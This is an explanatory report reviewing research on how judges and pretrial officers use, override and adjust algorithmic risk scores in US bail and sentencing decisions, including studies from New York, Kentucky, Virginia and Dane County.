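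The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest. The current charge seemed to mislead many judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people facing a serious one as dangerous.

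In the simulations, the city could have followed the algorithm to reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or to detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers measured crime mainly as missed hearings. Racial disparities would also have narrowed.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting what defendants would do. This model weighed recorded facts as the judges typically did, but without their private information or their noise. It still did better than the judges. If the judges' private information had generally helped more than their noise hurt, removing both should have made the decisions worse.

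These results are for New York's judges as a group. Rambachan points out that pooling them requires assuming they all share the same aims and have equally good private information. Rambachan therefore used the city's records from 2008 to 2013 to test judges one at a time, looking for errors in how each ranked defendants.

As the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains in a report that applies the method, the test assumes that a judge predicts accurately and knows things about the case that researchers cannot see. It identifies a mistake only if the judge's decisions are inconsistent with that assumption. Suppose half of the people a judge releases from one group of defendants miss court. The same judge detains people from another group, and quasi-random assignment shows that at most 35% of those detained would have missed court. If the two groups differ only in facts that should matter as signs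 of risk, neither private information nor any degree of caution can justify these decisions.

Even so, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and the other 80% did not necessarily predict well. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants at the extremes of risk, because judges responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk people. This fits the finding that judges released people at 48% and 75% risk at nearly the same rate.

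Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made these mistakes. Rambachan scored the results on a combination of the missed-hearing and detention rates, assuming the worst about anything the data left uncertain. Automating only the extreme cases in which the mistakes occurred never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%. Automating all of these judges' decisions could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how a policymaker weighed missed hearings against detention. This may be because the judges' private information is more useful in the less clear-cut cases.

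Since these records were made, New York City's judges have started receiving recommendations from a newer tool. It recommended release without bail or conditions in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. The New York results also may not apply to the tools in everyday use, because the researchers built their own machine learning models, and courts rarely use such models. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges did without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang identified some judges elsewhere who outperform an algorithm's recommendations.

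## What do judges do with a risk score in practice?

American judges are usually free to ignore a risk score, and they do so more often than they seem to realise. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendation. Court records from Kentucky and Virginia, however, show that judges granted leniency only about half the time when the tools recommended it.

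### A reform that faded in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky passed a law to slow the growth of its jail and prison population. Starting that June, pretrial officers had to tell judges each defendant's risk level, and the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which in practice could be as short as saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone.

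Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that about 90% of cases under the new policy qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, whereas judges had previously released only 32% of defendants that way. The state set the cutoff at 14 points on the tool's scale, but a cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' previous release rate.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, evaluated the reform in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among people at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, a decline that a one-year evaluation would have missed. Stevenson attributed it to judges "going back to their prior ways".

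It is less clear why they went back. Esthappan takes Stevenson's results as a sign that judges used the tool less as officials' initial support for it faded. Kentucky also replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, so judges in 2016 had a different tool from judges in 2011.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

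Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes judges' behaviour. In Kentucky, judges could already hear whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk before a reform in June 2011 added recommendations for the two lower levels. The reform did not change the formula, and it affected some cases and not others, so Albright could use it as a natural experiment.

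Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The tool was a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, and judges heard only the level. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the two periods comparable.

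After the law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released that way rose from 31% to 46%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, who gained no such recommendation. On these figures, judges still required money bail or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended against both.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is barely less risky than someone with 14, but after the reform only the person with 13 points received a lenient recommendation. The person with 14 points also had a "high" label and was more likely to have an earlier felony conviction, but both differences existed before the reform, so Albright could subtract their effect.

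| Scores compared | What differs at the cutoff | Gap in lenient decisions before the reform | Gap after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | Risk level and felony records; after the reform, also the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 and 6 | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

In the first row, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to only 16% of people with a risk score of 14, so the recommendation made lenient bail about 40% more likely for people near the cutoff.

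That could be an overestimate. Officers did not have to mention risk levels before the reform, so some judges may have been responding to hearing the level for the first time. The second row helps measure this, because people with 5 and 6 points had different risk levels but received the same recommendation. The gap between them before the reform was about 80% as large as after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in these marginal cases.

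A second check used people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave no new information. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study's main weakness is its short baseline. The state changed its scoring method in March 2011, which left less than three months of usable data from before the reform, and the estimates for that period are noisy. But the study's two methods gave consistent results, and leniency rose at every score from 0 to 13.

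### Who takes the blame for a mistake?

Kentucky's judges already had the forecasts, so new information probably doesn't explain most of the recommendations' effect. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge.

In Albright's model, a judge who releases a defendant without bail risks their own reputation. If p is the chance that the defendant commits pretrial misconduct and M is the harm to the judge if that happens, the expected harm from leniency is p × M. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and so stay in jail. If q is the chance of that and D is the harm that the judge attaches to jailing someone, the expected harm from money bail is q × D. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge who set money bail if the defendant pays and then offends, because being strict looks like the right call.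 The judge therefore sets money bail whenever p × M is greater than q × D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 30% and M is 10, so the expected penalty for leniency is 3. If q is 50% and D is 4, the expected penalty for money bail is 2, and the judge chooses bail. Now suppose the state recommends release. If the defendant offends, the judge can point to the state's advice, so M falls to 6 and the expected penalty for leniency falls to 1.8. The judge now chooses release, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

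Some judges have said this publicly. Albright quotes a report that New York City judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also expose officials to more blame if they ignore it. When a man released on low bail in Milwaukee went on to kill, critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

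The study does not measure blame directly, and other explanations are possible. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the advice than to give a reason for rejecting it. The second explanation seems weaker because Kentucky required little explanation from judges who rejected the advice.

Sentences for rape in Virginia became about 24% shorter overall after the state introduced a sentencing tool for sex offenders in 2001, even though the tool could only make the guidelines harsher. This surprising result also fits the idea that judges want protection from blame. A score above certain cutoffs raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing. People just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands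 of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines this tool and another for nonviolent offenders, and their 2019 working paper gives detailed figures.

The scores ranked offenders but gave no probability of reoffending, so judges could not have learned from them that sex offenders as a group were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made judges feel safer about giving a shorter sentence, and several judges told them it did. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a man whose crimes featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

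### Whom judges treated more leniently in Virginia

Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, which went statewide in 2002, had the opposite purpose. The state wanted to keep 25% of these offenders out of jail or prison, so the tool recommended diversion for people with low scores. Diversion meant probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison. The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison.

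The advice had some effect on sentencing, but judges often did not follow it. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion and 16% of those who were not.

Harsh overrides may have been common partly because Virginia judges didn't have to explain them. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, which included diverting someone with a high score. A low score added diversion to the permitted options but didn't remove the usual jail or prison term, so a judge could reject diversion without giving a written reason. Some judges may also have had no programs to divert people to. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges diverted low-risk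 offenders more often in counties that offered alternatives such as mental health treatment.

To find out whom judges favoured, Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence.

| Tool's advice | Share whom judges diverted | Under 23, compared with older people | Black people, compared with white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 44% | 6 to 7 points more likely to be diverted | No significant difference |
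| No diversion | 16% | 6 to 7 points more likely to be diverted | About 3 points less likely to be diverted |

Judges disagreed with the tool most clearly about age. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. This makes sense as a forecast, because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. After the tool arrived, the chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for people under 23 relative to older people. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 percentage points, so judges' overrides spared many young people from jail or prison.

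Judges were also more lenient than the tool towards women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were reluctant to separate mothers from their children and felt sympathy for people who had broken the law out of poverty. Neither reason is about predicting reoffending, and the researchers found no sign that judges departed from the tool because they had spotted risks it missed.

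The tool's effect on racial disparities is harder to interpret. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that it had widened the gap between Black and white defendants, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Among the half of judges who responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

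Some of the leniency and some of the racial difference may come from prosecutors rather than judges. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it.

### Two ways that overrides can widen a racial gap

In another version of the Kentucky study, Albright similarly found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Everyone at low or moderate risk received the same advice, but judges differed in how often they followed it.

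A judge might read the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to reject a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the publication that judges took "moderate" to mean nearly safe for a white defendant and a warning for a Black one.

The racial gap can also grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If judges in mostly white counties follow the advice and judges in counties with more Black residents ignore it, white defendants gain more overall. According to Stevenson and Doleac, regional differences of this kind explain most of the increase in racial disparities that earlier pretrial studies found, including one by Albright.

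A court system would need different remedies for the two problems. It would have to compare each judge's overrides for Black and white defendants with the same score to find the first. Every judge could pass that check even if the second problem existed. To fix the second, the state would have to persuade the reluctant counties to follow the advice.

### How judges explain their choices

Records of judges' decisions don't show their reasoning. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges, who are given pseudonyms, described three pressures: too little time, a legal duty to balance liberty against public safety, and fear of public criticism.

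Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and judges often received the file as the case began. Judge Brown said that when he had enough time, he looked for the reasons behind a high score to decide whether he agreed with it. When he was in a hurry, he went straight to the number, so he relied on it more and checked it less. Judge Williams paid attention only to very high or very low scores, because she learned little from middling ones.

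Judges with more time often compared the score with how serious they thought the charge was. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine. She may have had a good reason in the second case, since the tool did not consider weapons. But tools are partly meant to stop judges from relying on the charge, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that the charge misled many of the New York judges they studied.

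The interviews support Albright's theory about public criticism. Judge Jones said a judge's "worst nightmare" is releasing someone who then hurts a person. Judge Hall admitted that when he intended to set bail but a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he cited the score as a justification. Judges also knew that nobody would hold them accountable for detaining someone who would have been harmless. They therefore cited scores that supported their decisions, and when a score did not, they said they were deciding "despite" it.

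Esthappan concludes that scores mainly help judges to justify punishment. Kentucky seems to conflict with this, since recommendations there made judges more lenient, but the tools' different advice may explain the difference. Judges in Kentucky received lenient recommendations for 90% of defendants and none for the rest, so the recommendations could protect them from blame only for lenient decisions. A tool that also recommends strict conditions or detention can protect judges from blame for harsh decisions too, and makes it riskier for them to release someone with a high score.

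Judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately in interviews, and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience. The study also did not test whether the scores changed any outcomes.

### Officers can change a score before the judge sees it

Pretrial officers exercise discretion before judges see a risk score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing tools, requires an interview in jail, and its questions leave room for interpretation. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week in any job, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs.

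Some officers changed answers deliberately. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to qualifying for release, he would "play with" the entries for employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, he sometimes kept the new entries. The judge would then see no sign that he had adjusted the score.

Virginia also lets officers override the recommendation openly, with a written justification, but asks them to limit overrides to 15% of cases. Riley found that officers could avoid this limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their report. Officers in Kentucky have less discretion because state call centres calculate the PSA scores, but they still write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct that can persuade a judge to depart from the tool.

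Fear of blame affects officers as well as judges. One officer said he always advised against bail in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could blame his office if a judge released the person. He preferred to let "the judge override me". Another agency printed every report with a disclaimer that a computer had generated the recommendation and that it was not anyone's opinion.

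Other officers had reasons unrelated to blame. One opposed releasing homeless people who used heroin every day because she feared they would die, a danger the tool does not measure. Another never overrode the tool, believing it worked best if staff left it alone.

Judges sometimes have no score because the defendant wasn't interviewed. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender said courts then held the apparent refusal against the defendant.

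Officers' influence makes it harder to measure how much judges rely on risk assessment tools. If an officer has changed the inputs, a judge who appears to accept the tool's recommendation is accepting the officer's opinion. A judge who overrides the tool may only be agreeing with an officer who argued against it.

### Rubber-stamping or disregard?

Records show that judges in both Kentucky and Virginia rejected about half of the lenient recommendations they received from risk assessment tools. This is strong evidence against the worry, raised by critics of human oversight, that judges will approve whatever the tool recommends. Supporters of the tools worry instead that judges will ignore them.

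Some judges disregard the tools almost completely. Dasha Pruss found in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's sentencing tool. Riley cites this work for the idea that local norms and the way people receive information can influence whether they use a tool. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent tool's results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* (2020) that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool, although reformers had held up the state as a national model.

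But an average can hide particular cases in which judges rubber-stamp the score. Judge Brown, for example, goes straight to the number when rushed. Albright also cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl. Officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and their mistakes influenced the sentences that judges imposed. Guidelines are not risk scores, but judges had the same opportunity to notice an error and often seem to have missed it.

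Both fears can therefore be justified in the same courtroom. A judge might accept every high score without checking it and reject most low ones out of caution. That judge's overall override rate could look like that of someone who weighs each case, even though their decisions were nearly always strict. A court would notice this only if it counted harsh and lenient overrides separately, and even then it could not tell from the counts whether the judge had picked the right cases to override.

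## When judges override the tool, are they right?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used the bail decisions of 62 judges to test whether judges override a tool in the right cases. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it and 10% did better. They reported the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

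The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given its courts risk scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It uses them to recommend detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest and release for everyone else, often with phone or in-person check-ins.

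| Tool's advice | Cases | Share in which the judge overrode it | Pretrial misconduct among people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 12% | 14% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 54% | 29% |
| All | 37,855 | 18% | 16% |

Pretrial officers had recommended departing from the tool in 31% of the cases in which judges detained someone it would have released. The researchers also counted people as detained if they could not pay their bail, so a judge could make a harsh override without meaning to by setting bail higher than the defendant could pay. In 82% of the lenient overrides, the person got out by paying money bail.

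Of the people released against the tool's advice, 71% came back to court and stayed out of trouble. This does not show that the judges were better than the tool at telling who could safely be released, because a judge who released everybody could point to similar successes. Judges who make lenient overrides may only be willing to accept more risk.

### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

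Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by asking what would have happened if the tool had released the same number of people as the judge.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. A court could instead have used the tool to release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 68 of those 80 and 12 of the 20 with the highest scores.

| Who goes free | People | Pretrial misconduct |
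|---|---|---|
| Low scorers the judge released | 68 | 8 |
| High scorers the judge released | 12 | 6 |
| Everyone the judge released | 80 | 14 (17.5%) |
| Everyone the tool would have released | 80 | 10 (12.5%), an estimate |

The last row must be an estimate because 12 of the low scorers were in jail, so no one knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released (the selective labels problem). If none of them would have, the tool's rate would be 8 in 80, or 10%. If all of them would have, it would be 20 in 80, or 25%. The judge's 17.5% lies between the two, so this judge's records alone can't show whether the judge or the tool did better.

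Other judges' records can help, because this court's shifts assign cases to judges quasi-randomly. Suppose 12.1% of released low scorers commit misconduct when judges release 90% of them, and 12.3% do when judges release 95%. A straight line through these points reaches 12.5% at a release rate of 100%. At that rate, 10 of the 80 low scorers would commit misconduct if all were released, so about 2 of the 12 who were detained would have done so. The judge therefore detained 12 people who would have caused about 2 incidents and released 12 others who caused 6.

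In symbols, the effect of a judge's overrides is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool at the judge's release rate),

where M is the share of released people who commit misconduct. Here ΔM is 17.5 − 12.5, or 5 percentage points. A positive figure means the overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who is merely stricter than the tool, and detains the 30 highest scorers instead of the top 20, gets a ΔM of zero, because the tool would release the same 70 people at that rate.

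The researchers drew such a line for nine cutoffs on the tool's more detailed new-arrest scale. They estimated that misconduct would be 11.5% if the city released the 69% of defendants the tool rated safest, and 14.7% if it released everyone. They then connected these estimates to find the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate, which ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%.

They then adjusted for luck, since some judges had handled little more than 100 cases. This raised the share of judges who did worse than the tool from 76% to an estimated 90%. The share rose because the typical judge did worse than the tool, so a judge who appeared slightly better had probably been lucky.

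### What the overrides did

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues calculate that the city could have avoided about 300 offences and missed hearings a year by following the tool's ranking, without detaining more people.

The researchers also compared the judges' decisions with random release. If a court released people at random, the misconduct rate among those released would match the rate for all defendants, which the researchers put at 14.7%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than that.

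The judges did worse than a fairly simple tool. It adds up points, as the PSA does, much like a paper checklist, although the city had designed it for its own population and updated it several times. When the researchers built a machine learning model from the same facts, it reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%. The same test might well have come out differently in Dane County, where the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges did.

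### What the better judges did differently

To compare judges, the researchers split them into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. A judge counted as low-skill if the data gave at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and as high-skill otherwise, so even a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse would count as high-skill. The high-skill group therefore includes about 31% of the judges, although the study estimates that only 10% beat the tool. As a group, the 19 still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the tool's, while the rate for the other 43 was 3.5 points higher.

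The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and at similar points on the risk scale. Both groups also gave similar weight to the recorded facts. For example, both were much less likely than the tool to release people on probation or parole.

Angelova and colleagues therefore examined how judges used private information. They trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the tool. But the high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than the model of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did 2.8 points worse than theirs. When high-skill judges departed from their usual pattern, they tended to have a good reason, whereas the low-skill judges' departures mostly added noise.

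The details that made the best judges good are still mostly unidentified. The researchers coded the extra details in the reports that judges received. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a comparable local person, against 3 points for high-skill judges, although the address predicted little. Low-skill judges also gave too little weight to warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as an officer's note that the defendant posed a threat. Yet adding all these details to the imitation models explained barely any more of the gap between the groups.

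Judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial for something else. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case had almost no bearing on the next defendants, but the release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not detectably fall among high-skill ones, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Nearly all of the change affected non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and the misconduct rate had hardly changed. This looks like the fear of a notorious mistake that Esthappan's judges described.

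Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. The reports did not include what defendants could afford, so judges who set bail had to guess who would be released. High-skill judges relied more on supervision, drug and alcohol treatment, and orders to stay away from victims.

This suggests another explanation for their results. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a better record without being better at predicting who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may account for some of the high-skill judges' success. The two explanations have different implications for courts. If the conditions explain the success, a court could order more treatment and less bail while leaving the choice of whom to release to the tool.

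Judges who used to be police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that police work rewards fast decisions, but they had no direct evidence for this. In New York, judges who used to be prosecutors or police officers are more likely to detain people charged with violent felonies, and they set higher bail, according to Inquest, an online publication about criminal justice. The New York finding is about strictness, but former officers also did worse when judges were compared at equal release rates, which removes differences in strictness.

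The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what influences them when they set bail. High-skill judges said they put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on the defendant's race. This fits the court records, but it is weak evidence because the sample is small and judges may not report their use of race honestly.

### Can the estimates for detained people be trusted?

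The study's main technical risk is its assumption of a straight-line relationship. If the people whom even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the line implies, the study would overstate the tool's performance.

The table of overrides allows a rough check that barely depends on the line. Judges detained 3,784 people whom the tool would have released and released 3,142 whom it would have detained. Because these numbers are similar, the overrides could do as well as the tool's recommendations only if the two groups were about equally risky. Of the people released against the tool's advice, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of the low scorers whom judges released. The low scorers whom judges detained would therefore have had to be about twice as risky as those they released. The study's estimates imply that the detained group's risk was closer to 10%, although the margin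 of error is wide.

Angelova and colleagues also drew the line in other ways. In one version, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the tool beyond that point, and still found that 87% of judges did worse than the tool. Other versions gave figures as high as 98%.

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much weaker. It can be true only if the people a typical judge detained were safer on average than the people the judge released, even though about two in five detained defendants had the tool's highest score for new arrest. The share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41% to 92% depending on the researchers' method, and was only 20% when they counted missed hearings alone.

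### Were the judges trying to do something else?

The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which limits the problem of competing aims. A judge might still accept more missed hearings in order to prevent violence. But when the researchers counted only violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the tool, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did.

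Sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness does not explain the less accurate judges' poor results. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the tool between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

Angelova and colleagues also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges favoured one of them for reasons other than risk. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. But judges could have had other motives that these groups don't capture. A judge who released a risky defendant to keep a child out of care would still get a worse score, and the researchers could not tell from the court records who was a parent. That judge would have broken the city's rule, but many people would not call the decision a mistake.

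This court's procedure is probably a bigger reason for caution. Judges there generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything, and the prosecutor was almost never present. If Daniel had appeared in this court, the judge would probably have decided his case before he could mention the hospital. The study therefore gives good evidence about overrides based on paperwork, but much less about overrides after a proper hearing, where the case for private information is strongest.

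### Could a court pick out its good judges?

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people. The margin of error on that share is roughly plus or minus 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from none of the judges to about a fifth. Two of the alternative methods put the share at 2 to 3%. The study shows that judges differ a great deal, but it is less certain that any reliably beat the tool.

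The differences seem to last. The researchers took the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in both an earlier and a later half of their caseload and compared the two halves. A judge who did 1 point worse than another in the first half, relative to the tool, did about 0.7 points worse in the second. After allowing for noise, the correlation between the two halves was 0.64, so past results are a useful guide to future ones. But even a judge who is reliably better than colleagues can do worse than the tool.

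A court that wanted to give judges discretion according to their skill would therefore need track records, which take a long time to build. Angelova and colleagues warn that even with more than three years of data, their estimates are generally too imprecise to judge any one person. The court could not use seniority or legal training as a shortcut either. Barring former police officers from overriding the tool would be a crude rule, because the link between police experience and less skilled overrides rests on a small group of judges in one city and became statistically weaker when the researchers considered all the judges' characteristics together.

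Comparing judges with one another may be more practical than ranking them against a tool. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study by researchers at Duke and Sungkyunkwan universities of misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, reports that small formulas can capture most of the judges' decisions, but that in some cases judges differed substantially over similar defendants. A court could use such formulas to identify, for example, which judges treat an out-of-state address as a danger sign, and then check whether it is one. The formulas contain only what the court has recorded, so they would not show which judges make good use of other information.

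### Judges facing re-election

If judges override carelessly because nobody is watching, public attention might improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this around competitive, partisan elections for bail judges. It compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not, using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019.

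Shortly before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their earlier behavior afterwards. Their caseloads could hardly explain this, since about 20% of the defendants seen by each group of judges had a detention recommendation. The change fits Albright's account of blame, because an opponent can easily attack a judge for releasing someone against a tool's advice.

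Misconduct rates barely changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use the tool more effectively. The evidence for that is fairly weak. Even if the release rate for high-risk defendants fell by 10 points, only 2 more people in every 100 would go to jail, because few defendants had a detention recommendation. If three in ten of those jailed would otherwise have committed misconduct, the change would prevent less than one incident per 100 cases, which could easily go undetected in the records of 17 judges over a few months. The judges' return to normal after the election is more informative, because judges who had found the tool's advice worth following for its own sake would have had no reason to stop.

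## Do judges decide better with the tool than without it?

All the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study had access to the tool's recommendations, so the study could not show how they would have decided without the tool. A tool could still be worth having if judges override it badly, as long as they would do worse without it. The most direct way to find out is to give judges the score in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Dane County, Wisconsin, began doing this with the PSA in 2017. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes it as the first field experiment of its kind.

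### Who saw the score, and when?

Officials in Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, became interested in risk assessment partly because of concern about racial disparities. About 5% of residents were Black, while local campaigners cited figures that put the Black share of the jail population at 48%. The county worked with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which published interim results in Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*.

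The trial took place at the first hearing after an arrest, which local rules required within about 48 hours. At this hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave jail without paying, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money. The commissioner can also set conditions such as regular check-ins or drug tests.

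In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner received a printout with the PSA scores and a recommendation on bail and supervision from the county's own grid. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also had access to it. In the other half, none of them did. The commissioner could always reject the recommendation. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. The trial excluded people who had only received a citation from police and people who had paid the standard bail for a misdemeanour before any hearing.

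Chance alone determined which hearings had a printout, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way, including in facts that only the commissioner could see. The researchers therefore did not need to estimate what one judge's defendants would have done if another judge had heard their cases.

### More cash bail for high scorers, but no less crime

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. People with high scores received cash bail more often than similar people in the control group, and people with low scores received it less often. The change was clear among those who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest.

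| Decision for people who scored 5 for a new arrest | With the printout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Across all scores, 28% of people in the group with the printout were arrested or cited again before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness. The tool did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for or do any measurable harm.

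The printout may have made decisions more uniform. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less among people whose commissioner had the printout. Uniformity could be a benefit even if crime stays the same, because a defendant's bail should not depend on who is on duty. But less variation overall does not prove that commissioners treated similar people more alike, because they could also have been ignoring differences that mattered.

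### How to compare errors that nobody can count

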